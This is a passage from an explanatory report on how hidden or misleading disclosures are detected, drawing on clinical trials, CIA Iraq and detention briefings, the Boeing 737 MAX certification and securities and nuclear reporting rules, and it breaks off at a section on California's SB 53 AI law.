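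The journal had not retracted the original article when the reanalysis appeared in September 2015. Researchers still have to work around such problems. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) limited their review, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, to results they could verify at the source, partly because earlier reanalyses had exposed serious misreporting in influential trials.

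### Public registration

Trial registration gives everyone some of the information the FDA has. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry before it starts and state what they will measure, so readers can check the published article against the entry. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005 registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

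Turner and colleagues think these rules probably did much to improve reporting, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have done the same. Enforcement was weak. By the time of their 2022 paper, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

Registration also does not require a journal to publish a disappointing result. Under a newer format, Registered Reports, editors decide whether to accept a study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

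### Redactions that need a reason

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, went further and began publishing companies' clinical reports under Policy 0070. The published material includes protocols, study reports and statistical methods, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. EMA suspended the policy in 2018 and planned a phased relaunch from September 2023.

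A company may ask to redact commercially confidential information, but it must justify each redaction in a table that gives the page and section. EMA rejects requests when the information is already public or the reason is inadequate, and it tells companies not to black out whole paragraphs or pages. AI laws now set their own redaction rules, but EMA has already reported how its system worked. EMA (2023) reports that it had published 46 sets of documents on Covid-19 products. Companies requested confidentiality redactions in seven of them, and EMA accepted some in three. The accepted redactions affected 21 pages, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and covered matters such as detailed manufacturing information.

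Some redactions are temporary. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2024) includes new rules for withholding interim results while a study is still blinded, because releasing them early could reveal who is taking the drug and spoil the trial.

A reader of a published study report could have discovered that the favourable outcomes in Study 329 were not in the protocol. But in the report, the company used the label "emotional lability" for what clinicians had described as suicidal behaviour. Finding the original descriptions required individual patient records. When EMA relaunched the policy, it was unlikely to start publishing those records soon.

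Companies can also avoid the redaction rules by leaving confidential information out of their study reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised that this is the safest way to protect such information. EMA would then have no redaction to reject, and readers would see no mark showing that something had been left out.

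## Two Senate inquiries into intelligence briefings: Iraq's weapons and CIA detention

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and can read documents the agency keeps from the public. It has twice used this access to check what the CIA told others. In 2004 it compared a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons with the version the CIA had published before the war. In 2014 it released the summary of a study in which its staff checked the CIA's claims about its detention programme, many of them made in secret, against the agency's cables and emails.

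### The estimate and the white paper

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a subject, along with any disagreement among them. In September 2002 senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons, because Congress was about to vote on going to war. Such estimates commonly take months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, but the agencies finished this one in weeks. On 4 October the CIA released to the public *Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a 28-page white paper on the same subject. Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, calls it the only comprehensive assessment the public saw before the war.

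Members of Congress could read the classified estimate only in a secure room. In Frontline's *the october '02 national intelligence estimate*, a collection of interviews, the former CIA officer Vincent Cannistraro says most of those who went read just the summary and conclusions. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, had often heard that only about six members read the estimate, and he suspected it was true. If so, most of Congress may have voted knowing little more than the public did.

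In July 2003 the White House released the estimate's key judgements, the conclusions at the front, which allowed outsiders to compare them with the white paper. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them and underlines every word absent from the white paper. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller made a similar comparison in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The Senate committee, which had the whole estimate, published its own comparison in July 2004 in a 511-page report on prewar intelligence.

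| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed | "Some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons |
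| Unmanned aircraft | The Air Force's intelligence director did not agree that Iraq was developing them mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" thought they were probably for biological agents |

By the Carnegie Endowment's count, the white paper dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. An intelligence analyst might not have needed them, since everything in an estimate is a judgement. But most readers of the white paper were not analysts, and without those words they had little reason to suspect that the agencies' claim that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons was an inference.

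The agencies had also written that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, which they put at between 100 and 500 metric tons. The CIA dropped this caveat from the white paper and changed the figure in the key judgements to "a few hundred" tons, though it gave the full range on page 10. As with the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, readers who stopped after the opening pages got a firmer number than the agencies had given.

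Agencies disagreed over whether Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or for artillery rockets. "Most" and "some" were accurate as a count of agencies, but readers could not tell that the doubters included the Department of Energy, which Priest describes as the government's best experts on nuclear technology. However, Tenet (2003), in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, notes that the Department of Energy still believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that an army intelligence centre thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Readers who knew which agency held which view could have weighed all of this themselves.

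The Air Force had argued that the small size of Iraq's drones strongly suggested they were for reconnaissance, though they could in principle carry chemical or biological agents. The CIA left this dissent out of the white paper. President Bush cited the threat from the drones in a televised speech that month.

### What the CIA cut and what it added

The agencies had ranked their confidence in the estimate's main conclusions as high, moderate or low. They had low confidence in their ability to say whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States covertly, or whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he appeared to be avoiding such attacks for the time being, because exposure would give Washington a stronger case for war. The CIA left the rankings and this judgement out of the white paper. Three days after its release, Bush said Iraq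 could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists.

The CIA also added the words "including potentially against the US Homeland" to the white paper, at the end of a list of ways Iraq could deliver biological weapons, such as bombs and covert operatives. The estimate's list did not include those words. Elsewhere in the estimate, the agencies had considered attacks on American soil and thought them likely if Saddam feared an imminent threat to his regime, but the white paper's new phrase raised the possibility without that condition. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could tell the Senate panel who had inserted the phrase.

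Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, slightly overstated the pattern when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards more danger. Mathews and Miller found several cuts that made the key judgements less alarming, including the removal of a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The CIA may have made some of these cuts to protect its sources, but that could not explain the removal of "we judge" or the confidence rankings, neither of which would have helped Iraq identify informants.

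Other edits were harmless. For example, the agencies had written that, without foreign nuclear material, Iraq probably could not build a bomb until 2007 to 2009, and the CIA changed the dates to "the last half of the decade".

### The officials' explanations

The intelligence officer who wrote the white paper told the committee that he had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style. He said he had not known whether the intelligence agencies or the government as a whole would publish it, and "we" would make no sense if the government did. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper in which the agencies had expressed uncertainty without using "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq could". The officer's account may well be honest, but it doesn't explain why he didn't use similar phrases to keep the uncertainty.

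McLaughlin gave Frontline a different explanation. He said the CIA had started the white paper months before the estimate and then set it aside. When someone asked for it in the autumn, staff added part of the estimate as a summary, and the result was "kind of stitched together in the last minute". He denied any intention to present something different. The dates support his account. According to Priest, work began in May 2002 after a request at a White House meeting, and Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, identifies a draft from July.

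But this explains the body of the white paper better than its key judgements. By McLaughlin's account, the summary came from the estimate, so whoever added it had the original wording and changed it. Haste is a poor explanation for removing the same kind of phrase five times, though it could account for a dropped footnote.

McLaughlin was right on one point. The CIA had mentioned the dispute over the tubes, although some critics claimed it had not. Tenet's defence in August 2003, that the agencies encouraged and recorded dissent, was also true of the classified estimate. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found more serious dissents to its key findings than in any other declassified estimate. That record makes the white paper harder to defend, because the dissents could have been copied from the estimate.

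David Kay, who later led the search for the weapons, told Frontline that the difference between the classified estimate and the white paper was "practically trivial". He had read the classified estimate hoping for new evidence and found very little that he had not known in 1998. Neither version offered much to a weapons inspector looking for leads, but the white paper was misleading about how sure the agencies were and who disagreed, which was what a member of Congress needed to know.

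The changes came to light quickly because some people had both texts. Democrats on the committee protested as soon as they saw the white paper, and the committee's chairman, Bob Graham, pressed the CIA to declassify more. Within days Tenet sent a letter, which the CIA made public, disclosing that Saddam was unlikely to start a chemical or biological attack on the United States unless American military action provoked him. Tenet had originally resisted producing the estimate, and Priest points out that the distortions would have been much harder to detect if it had never been written.

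The CIA first proposed redacting about half of the committee's report, according to news accounts cited in the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). A month of negotiation reduced the redactions to 16 per cent, but large parts of the pages about the white paper were still blacked out on the day of release.

### A sentence that did not change

The most important sentence, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", appears in both texts, so comparing them line by line would not have revealed a problem with it. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the committee concluded the agencies did not have enough information to state this with certainty. They could reasonably have inferred it from Iraq's purchases and its incomplete accounts of old stocks, but they had presented the inference as knowledge in the classified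 estimate itself.

The committee discovered this by reading the underlying intelligence. It did the same for the unmanned aircraft and found that most analysts thought Iraq wanted them for conventional missions. In the white paper, the CIA had written that "most analysts" believed the opposite. Only the earlier reporting showed that this was wrong. Compared with the estimate alone, the phrase looks like a small improvement because it at least hints at disagreement.

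Britain had a similar problem. Its government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, and in 2004 a review led by Lord Butler examined both. Butler found that officials had written some of the assessments for military planners, who need to prepare for the worst, and that the caveats were lost when others condensed the assessments for the dossier. He said readers may have thought there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was (RFE/RL, 2004). He also thought the government should have left out the prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians and called any blame collective, according to the Acronym Institute. The prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted the conclusions in full. The later Iraq Inquiry heard in *Iraq WMD assessments,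 July to September 2002* that the Joint Intelligence Committee has since put a box on the front page of each assessment describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. This helps people who summarise the assessments, provided they include what the box says.

### The detention study

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some of them to coercive methods it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". It told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these techniques were necessary because they produced intelligence the government could not have obtained otherwise. As evidence, officials cited plots they had stopped and terrorists they had captured. Justice Department lawyers relied on such claims when they advised that the techniques were lawful.

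The Senate committee began its study in March 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff examined more than six million pages of CIA records, including cables, emails, intelligence reports and briefing notes. The committee approved the full study in December 2012. It is more than 6,700 pages long and still classified. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*.

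The CIA had made much the same claims to everyone, so the staff could not compare a full version with a public one. Instead, they picked the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often or most prominently and searched the records for when the information behind each one first appeared. They then checked who had supplied it, whether the CIA had already used the techniques on that person, and whether another source had supplied it earlier.

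The committee found all 20 claims wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee revealed during or after the techniques. In others, the detainee had given the information before the CIA used the techniques on him, or had only confirmed what the government already knew.

### Tracing the Padilla claim

One of the 20 concerned José Padilla, an American suspected of planning to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". CIA officials said the techniques had exposed him by getting information from Abu Zubaydah, a detainee captured in Pakistan in March 2002. Justice Department lawyers cited this claim in a May 2005 memorandum that found the techniques lawful.

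The records showed a different order of events. In April 2002 Pakistani officials alerted the CIA to a suspicious traveller, whom they identified as Padilla. On the night of 20 April, Abu Zubaydah told agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about two men who had come to him with a plan for a dirty bomb. He did not give their real names, but CIA officers connected his description with the Pakistani report. The FBI arrested Padilla in Chicago on 8 May. The CIA began using its newly approved techniques on Abu Zubaydah on 4 August, about 15 weeks after he described the men.

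In its June 2013 response to the study, the CIA objected that interrogators had been depriving Abu Zubaydah of sleep before he spoke in April, and that sleep deprivation later became one of the approved techniques. The objection has some force, because it means the case is not a clear example of information given freely. But the Pakistani report did not come from his interrogation, and the lawyers were assessing a programme that had not yet begun in April. The CIA also conceded that it had concluded early on that the dirty bomb plan would never have worked, and had not consistently stopped citing the plot until 2007.

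### The replies

In the rest of its response, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme, had managed it badly at first and had made some inaccurate claims. It denied having misled anyone systematically or on purpose, and it defended most of the 20 examples. It took no position on whether interrogators could have obtained the same information by other means. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, said after the summary came out that the answer was unknowable.

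That reply weakens the CIA's original case more than it weakens the study. The agency had told lawyers and legislators that the techniques were necessary, and officials had no basis for that claim if nobody can know whether it was true.

The CIA had a better argument about what counts as available information. An agency may have a name in its files for years without noticing that it matters. The CIA argued that this had happened with the courier who eventually led it to Osama bin Laden, and that detainees' statements had shown analysts which old reports to take seriously. The committee pointed out that the CIA had the most important information about the courier from other sources, and that the detainee who said most about him had done so before the CIA used the techniques on him. Both accounts could be partly true, because a dated report proves that the CIA had a fact, but not that anyone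 there had understood it. The CIA's objection therefore counts against the committee's weaker examples, in which a detainee had confirmed something already on file, but not where the detainee had spoken before the techniques began.

Six of the committee's Republican members published a long dissent. They argued that the programme had produced valuable intelligence, that the staff had read some records selectively, and that the committee had not interviewed the people involved. The last objection attracted the most attention. The majority explained that CIA officers were unlikely to talk because the Justice Department had been conducting a criminal investigation into interrogations. The staff instead used records of existing interviews, including many by the CIA's inspector general. The dissenters replied that the investigation ended in August 2012, more than three months before the committee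 approved the study and more than two years before it published the summary.

The committee should probably have tried again to interview officials. How much the lack of interviews matters depends on the finding. The order of events in the Padilla case rests on dated cables, so it stands without interviews. Findings about what officials knew or intended are less secure. For example, the committee counted at least 119 detainees, whereas the CIA had told Congress there were fewer than 100. In January 2009 an officer wrote in an email that Michael Hayden, then the director, had told him to keep the number at 98 and to choose whatever date made that work. Hayden later said he had wanted his staff to settle the right number and report it to his successor. The email proves that the count was in doubt inside the CIA, but the committee had only one person's note as evidence of Hayden's motive and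 should have asked him about it.

The CIA also withheld more than 9,000 documents from the committee while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. The missing documents leave more doubt about what the White House knew than about what detainees said and when.

Readers of the summary cannot check it against the classified study either, so they depend on the CIA and the Republican dissenters to point out discrepancies. Both had read the study and had strong reasons to do so. Most of their published objections are to the committee's evidence and reasoning, not to how the summary reports the study.

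### What each method can detect

Comparing the versions given to different audiences takes little expertise, and senators did it in 2002 in time to get more information before the vote. But, as with the Reactor Safety Study, a comparison misses any error that appears in both versions. If Senate staff had compared the CIA's secret briefings on detention with its public statements, they would have found the same claims of success in both and might have concluded that the public account was accurate.

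Hayden's April 2007 testimony to the committee shows that secrecy does not guarantee accuracy. He testified in a closed session to people entitled to the full facts. In an appendix of more than 30 pages, the staff compared his statements with CIA records and found many of the statements inaccurate.

Tracing a claim to records made at the time can expose an error that appears in every version. The people who wrote the cables in April 2002 did not know that anyone would later dispute the order of events, so they had no reason to alter it. The method fails where nobody wrote anything down, or where the agency under investigation controls the archive. The committee's staff worked on computers supplied by the CIA, and in 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that the staff had been able to read.

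Tracing is also slow. By the time the committee approved its study, President Obama had ended the detention programme almost four years earlier.

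## The Boeing 737 MAX: one regulator, two groups of officials

Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had different information about the same software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency's test pilots learned that Boeing had made the software much more powerful, but the officials who decided what training airline pilots needed did not, nor did the FAA engineer who reviewed the software's safety assessment. The software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

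### What MCAS did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 and gave it larger engines to save fuel. The engines made the nose tend to rise in a wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew at roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Airline pilots would not normally fly this manoeuvre, but the FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in it.

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in January 2021, Boeing admitted that MCAS could originally activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing also admitted that it later extended the system's range down to Mach 0.2, so MCAS could activate at nearly any speed, including just after take-off, if the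 aircraft registered a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing also increased MCAS's power to push the nose down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air plane. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew lacked the information that might have helped them most. On their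 flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In Ethiopia, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times in a six-minute flight, and 157 people died.

### Two decisions about one aircraft

The FAA had to decide whether the design met airworthiness standards and how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Different staff made the two decisions and reported to different managers. Certification engineers needed to know how MCAS could fail and whether pilots could recover. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set the training, needed to know when pilots might encounter MCAS.

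The training group graded the differences between an old and a new model from Level A to Level E. For Level B, a pilot could take a course on a tablet in a few hours, while Level D generally meant travelling to a full-flight simulator. The group's published report gave its decision and determined which systems Boeing had to describe in manuals and training materials. If the report left out a system, pilots might never read about it.

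Boeing had made Level B one of its design goals for the aircraft, mainly because it would save airlines money. Boeing estimated the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million, and prosecutors later based the company's fine on that figure.

Boeing also divided the work between a group that dealt with the certification engineers and a small team of technical pilots that supplied information to the training group. Mark Forkner led the second team as chief technical pilot. According to the statement of facts, the chief technical pilot wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

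### Who knew what, and when

At the request of the transportation secretary and members of Congress, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of the certification. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* and Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) describe its findings. These sources and the statement of facts give this sequence.

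| Date | What happened | What FAA staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Boeing mentioned MCAS in early meetings | Officials had few details |
| June 2015 | Boeing briefed the training group | The group learned that MCAS worked only in high-speed wind-up turns |
| 2016 | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased its power | Flight-test staff knew, but the training group and key certification engineers did not |
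| 16 August 2016 | The training group provisionally chose Level B | It still assumed the original design |
| 15 November 2016 | Boeing's technical pilots discussed low-speed activation in a simulator | They did not tell the training group |
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certified the aircraft | It had by then delegated all the certification plans to Boeing |
| 5 July 2017 | The training group published its report, with Level B and no mention of MCAS | It still assumed the original design |
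| After 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashed | The training group learned of the wider range |

Boeing had decided how to present MCAS well before it changed the design. Minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013 record a decision to describe it as a modification of an existing system. The description was defensible, because manufacturers often build new functions on old ones, but the minutes show that Boeing chose it so that the FAA would not require more training.

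### How a true statement became false

Boeing's briefing to the training group in June 2015 was accurate, because MCAS then worked only in a high-speed wind-up turn. The group made its provisional Level B decision on that understanding. The chief technical pilot acknowledged in an email that the approval was based on an assumption of "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November 2016 he wrote about a possible change to another part of the flight controls, and warned that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to Level B.

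Five days later, he was flying the simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. The exchange suggests that the FAA's false belief began by accident and that Boeing's engineers had not told their own colleagues.

On 17 November the training group sent Boeing a draft of its report that mentioned MCAS. Boeing returned it on 22 November with a request from its chief technical pilot to delete the reference: "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." The group had agreed to this, and the reason was correct at the time, but by November MCAS could activate in almost any phase of an ordinary flight. In January 2017 the pilot repeated the request and described MCAS as "way outside" normal operation. The FAA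 official who agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual told investigators that he had also assumed that MCAS still had its original design.

The 2015 briefing became misleading without anyone altering it. The request matched the briefing, so a reader would have had to check the request against the aircraft to find the discrepancy.

Buhl and colleagues' imagined AI safety case includes an expiry condition. Such a condition works only if someone who learns of a change has to tell whoever relied on the old design. This applies both to changes to an aircraft's controls and to changes to an AI model's safeguards after outside testing. Boeing admitted that its technical pilots understood that they were responsible for passing on this kind of information.

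### Knowledge in the wrong office

Prosecutors acknowledged that other Boeing staff had disclosed the wider range of MCAS to FAA personnel responsible for airworthiness. This counts strongly in Boeing's favour, because a company trying to hide the change from the whole FAA would hardly have told the agency's test pilots. But the inspector general found that information was also missing on the certification side, where the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the system's increased power when he recommended letting Boeing take over its approval.

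A record that Boeing had "told the FAA" would therefore have been true, but it would not have shown that either decision rested on the right facts. The test pilots knew about the change and the training group knew which decision depended on the old design, but nobody at the FAA had put the two together. The inspector general blamed poor communication both within the FAA and between the FAA and Boeing. Every office that had relied on the earlier design should have received notice of the change.

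Boeing also kept two relevant analyses to itself. In one, its engineers classed an angle-of-attack sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but acceptable, because they thought it extremely unlikely. They revised the other in 2016, after increasing MCAS's power, and concluded that pilots who took more than 10 seconds to react could lose the aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds. An FAA engineer who saw both numbers might have asked how often a crew facing several alarms would take more than 10 seconds.

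Boeing did not consider the sensor analysis a document it had to submit, and the FAA did not have to review it. By then the FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing. The Columbian reports that Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification projects in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. Many of the Boeing engineers who did this work on the FAA's behalf had told the inspector general in an earlier survey that managers put undue pressure on them.

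The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* notes that some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, less powerful version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating it. The results may have been accurate, but they were for a version that airlines would not fly.

### How investigators found the gap

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's training group asked how MCAS had been left out of its report. Boeing replied in a presentation that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" the removal. The FAA had agreed, but Boeing didn't mention that a change to MCAS had invalidated the reason for removing it, or that two of Boeing's technical pilots had discussed that change in November 2016. According to the statement of facts, one of them had also misled an FAA official about when he learned of the change.

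In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. Several certification engineers said they had never before had complete information about how it worked. By comparing the safety assessment with the aircraft as built, they could find that its description of MCAS was out of date, but not who at Boeing had realised this or when.

Investigators needed internal records to establish what had happened. House committee staff obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted two dozen official interviews. Successive versions of the training report showed that Boeing had asked the FAA to remove mention of MCAS. Dated chat messages showed that, a week before that November request, Boeing's technical pilots had discussed MCAS activating at low speed. Without the messages, the deletion would have looked like a routine edit that both sides had accepted.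 Prosecutors also had to wait for Boeing's cooperation, and complained that the company had frustrated their investigation for the first six months.

The training group learned of MCAS's wider range after the first crash, but the 737 MAX kept flying. Boeing was already proposing changes when the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later. So the failure to inform the training group in 2016 cannot fully explain the second crash.

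The House committee blamed Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that this might be true and took it as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and committee Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general had no such political role, and his office found the same failure to share information. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, writes that the inspector general's final report, published in February 2021, also found continuing weaknesses in the FAA's guidance.

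### The chief technical pilot's acquittal

Federal prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of all four counts that reached trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS, that his chat messages concerned a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat.

The messages partly support this defence. He wrote that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim", and that this was what a simulator engineer thought was happening, which is not the same as knowing how the real aircraft behaved. The strongest evidence against the defence is that, according to the statement of facts, a senior engineer confirmed to him around that time that MCAS could activate outside high-speed wind-up turns. The engineer also suggested that he ask specialists for details.

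Boeing and the prosecutors had negotiated the statement of facts without Forkner, and the agreement left him free to contradict it at his own trial. Boeing also had an interest in an account that confined the wrongdoing to two employees. Prosecutors said they did not appoint an independent monitor partly because few people were involved and senior management had not helped them. The 2013 minutes complicate this account because they show other Boeing officials planning how to avoid extra training. They do not show anyone planning to hide the later expansion, which had not yet happened.

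Prosecutors failed to prove fraud against Forkner, but the verdict did not establish that the training group knew about the change. The inspector general had found in 2020 that the responsible official did not know about it.

### The case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group. They agreed to defer the prosecution for three years if Boeing improved its compliance programme and paid $2.51 billion. The total included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million.

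In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the US Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

The government dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms of the new deal as another $444.5 million for families, a further $243.6 million fine, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. Forkner's acquittal made that plausible, but Boeing's position was weaker than his because it had promised in 2021 not to contradict the statement of facts if the case went ahead.

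O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to block it. Some families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The court rejected the appeal on 31 March 2026. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late.

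The court refused in May 2026 to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that payments from the new fund were about to start. Divided equally among the estates of the 346 victims, the fund provides about $1.28 million for each.

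## What AI laws require each reader to be told

Prosecutors charged Boeing under a general law against defrauding the government, so the case depended on who had deceived which officials. Lawmakers can also decide in advance what a company must tell each reader. For decades, US rules have specified what companies must tell investors and nuclear regulators, and California began applying its own disclosure rules to AI developers in January 2026.

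### Half-truths and silence

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids companies to lie to investors or to leave out a material fact if the omission makes something they did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the part of the rule on omissions, Rule 10b-5(b), does not cover a company that says nothing.

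A subsidiary of Macquarie stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 per cent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 per cent. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had broken Item 303, a separate regulation that requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income.

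The justices decided unanimously that breaking Item 303 was not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5. Moab had to identify a statement that the omission had made misleading. The Court distinguished such half-truths from "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and its silence has no special significance. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Macquarie had told any half-truths.

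In the invented chatbot filter example, the developer told a half-truth by writing that the filter "had no failures in final testing". Publishing nothing about the filter would have been a pure omission, and investors could not have sued over it under this rule. A company subject only to this rule can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying less.

Congress can remove that incentive by listing what a company must disclose. Under Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, for example, a company is liable if it leaves a required material fact out of its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, can still enforce Item 303 itself.

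All these rules depend on what counts as material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court later said that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its size. By that standard, even a small chance of a disaster can be material.

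Since 2000, Regulation FD has required listed companies to make public any material information they give to analysts or large shareholders. The rule exempts information given to people who agree to keep it confidential, so a company can still show an outside reviewer more than it shows the public.

### Complete and accurate in all material respects

Nuclear operators have a stricter duty. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information they give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An operator that leaves out a material fact breaks the rule even if everything it reports is true.

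The best-known case is Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant run by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about cracks in the nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel. The company described its past inspections without making clear that boric acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing parts of the lid. It persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February 2002 instead of shutting down by the end of December. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant.

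In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, partly for the incomplete and inaccurate information. The next year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The rule gave the NRC grounds to punish the company, but the NRC learned of the damage only because workers inspected the lid.

### What SB 53 gives each reader

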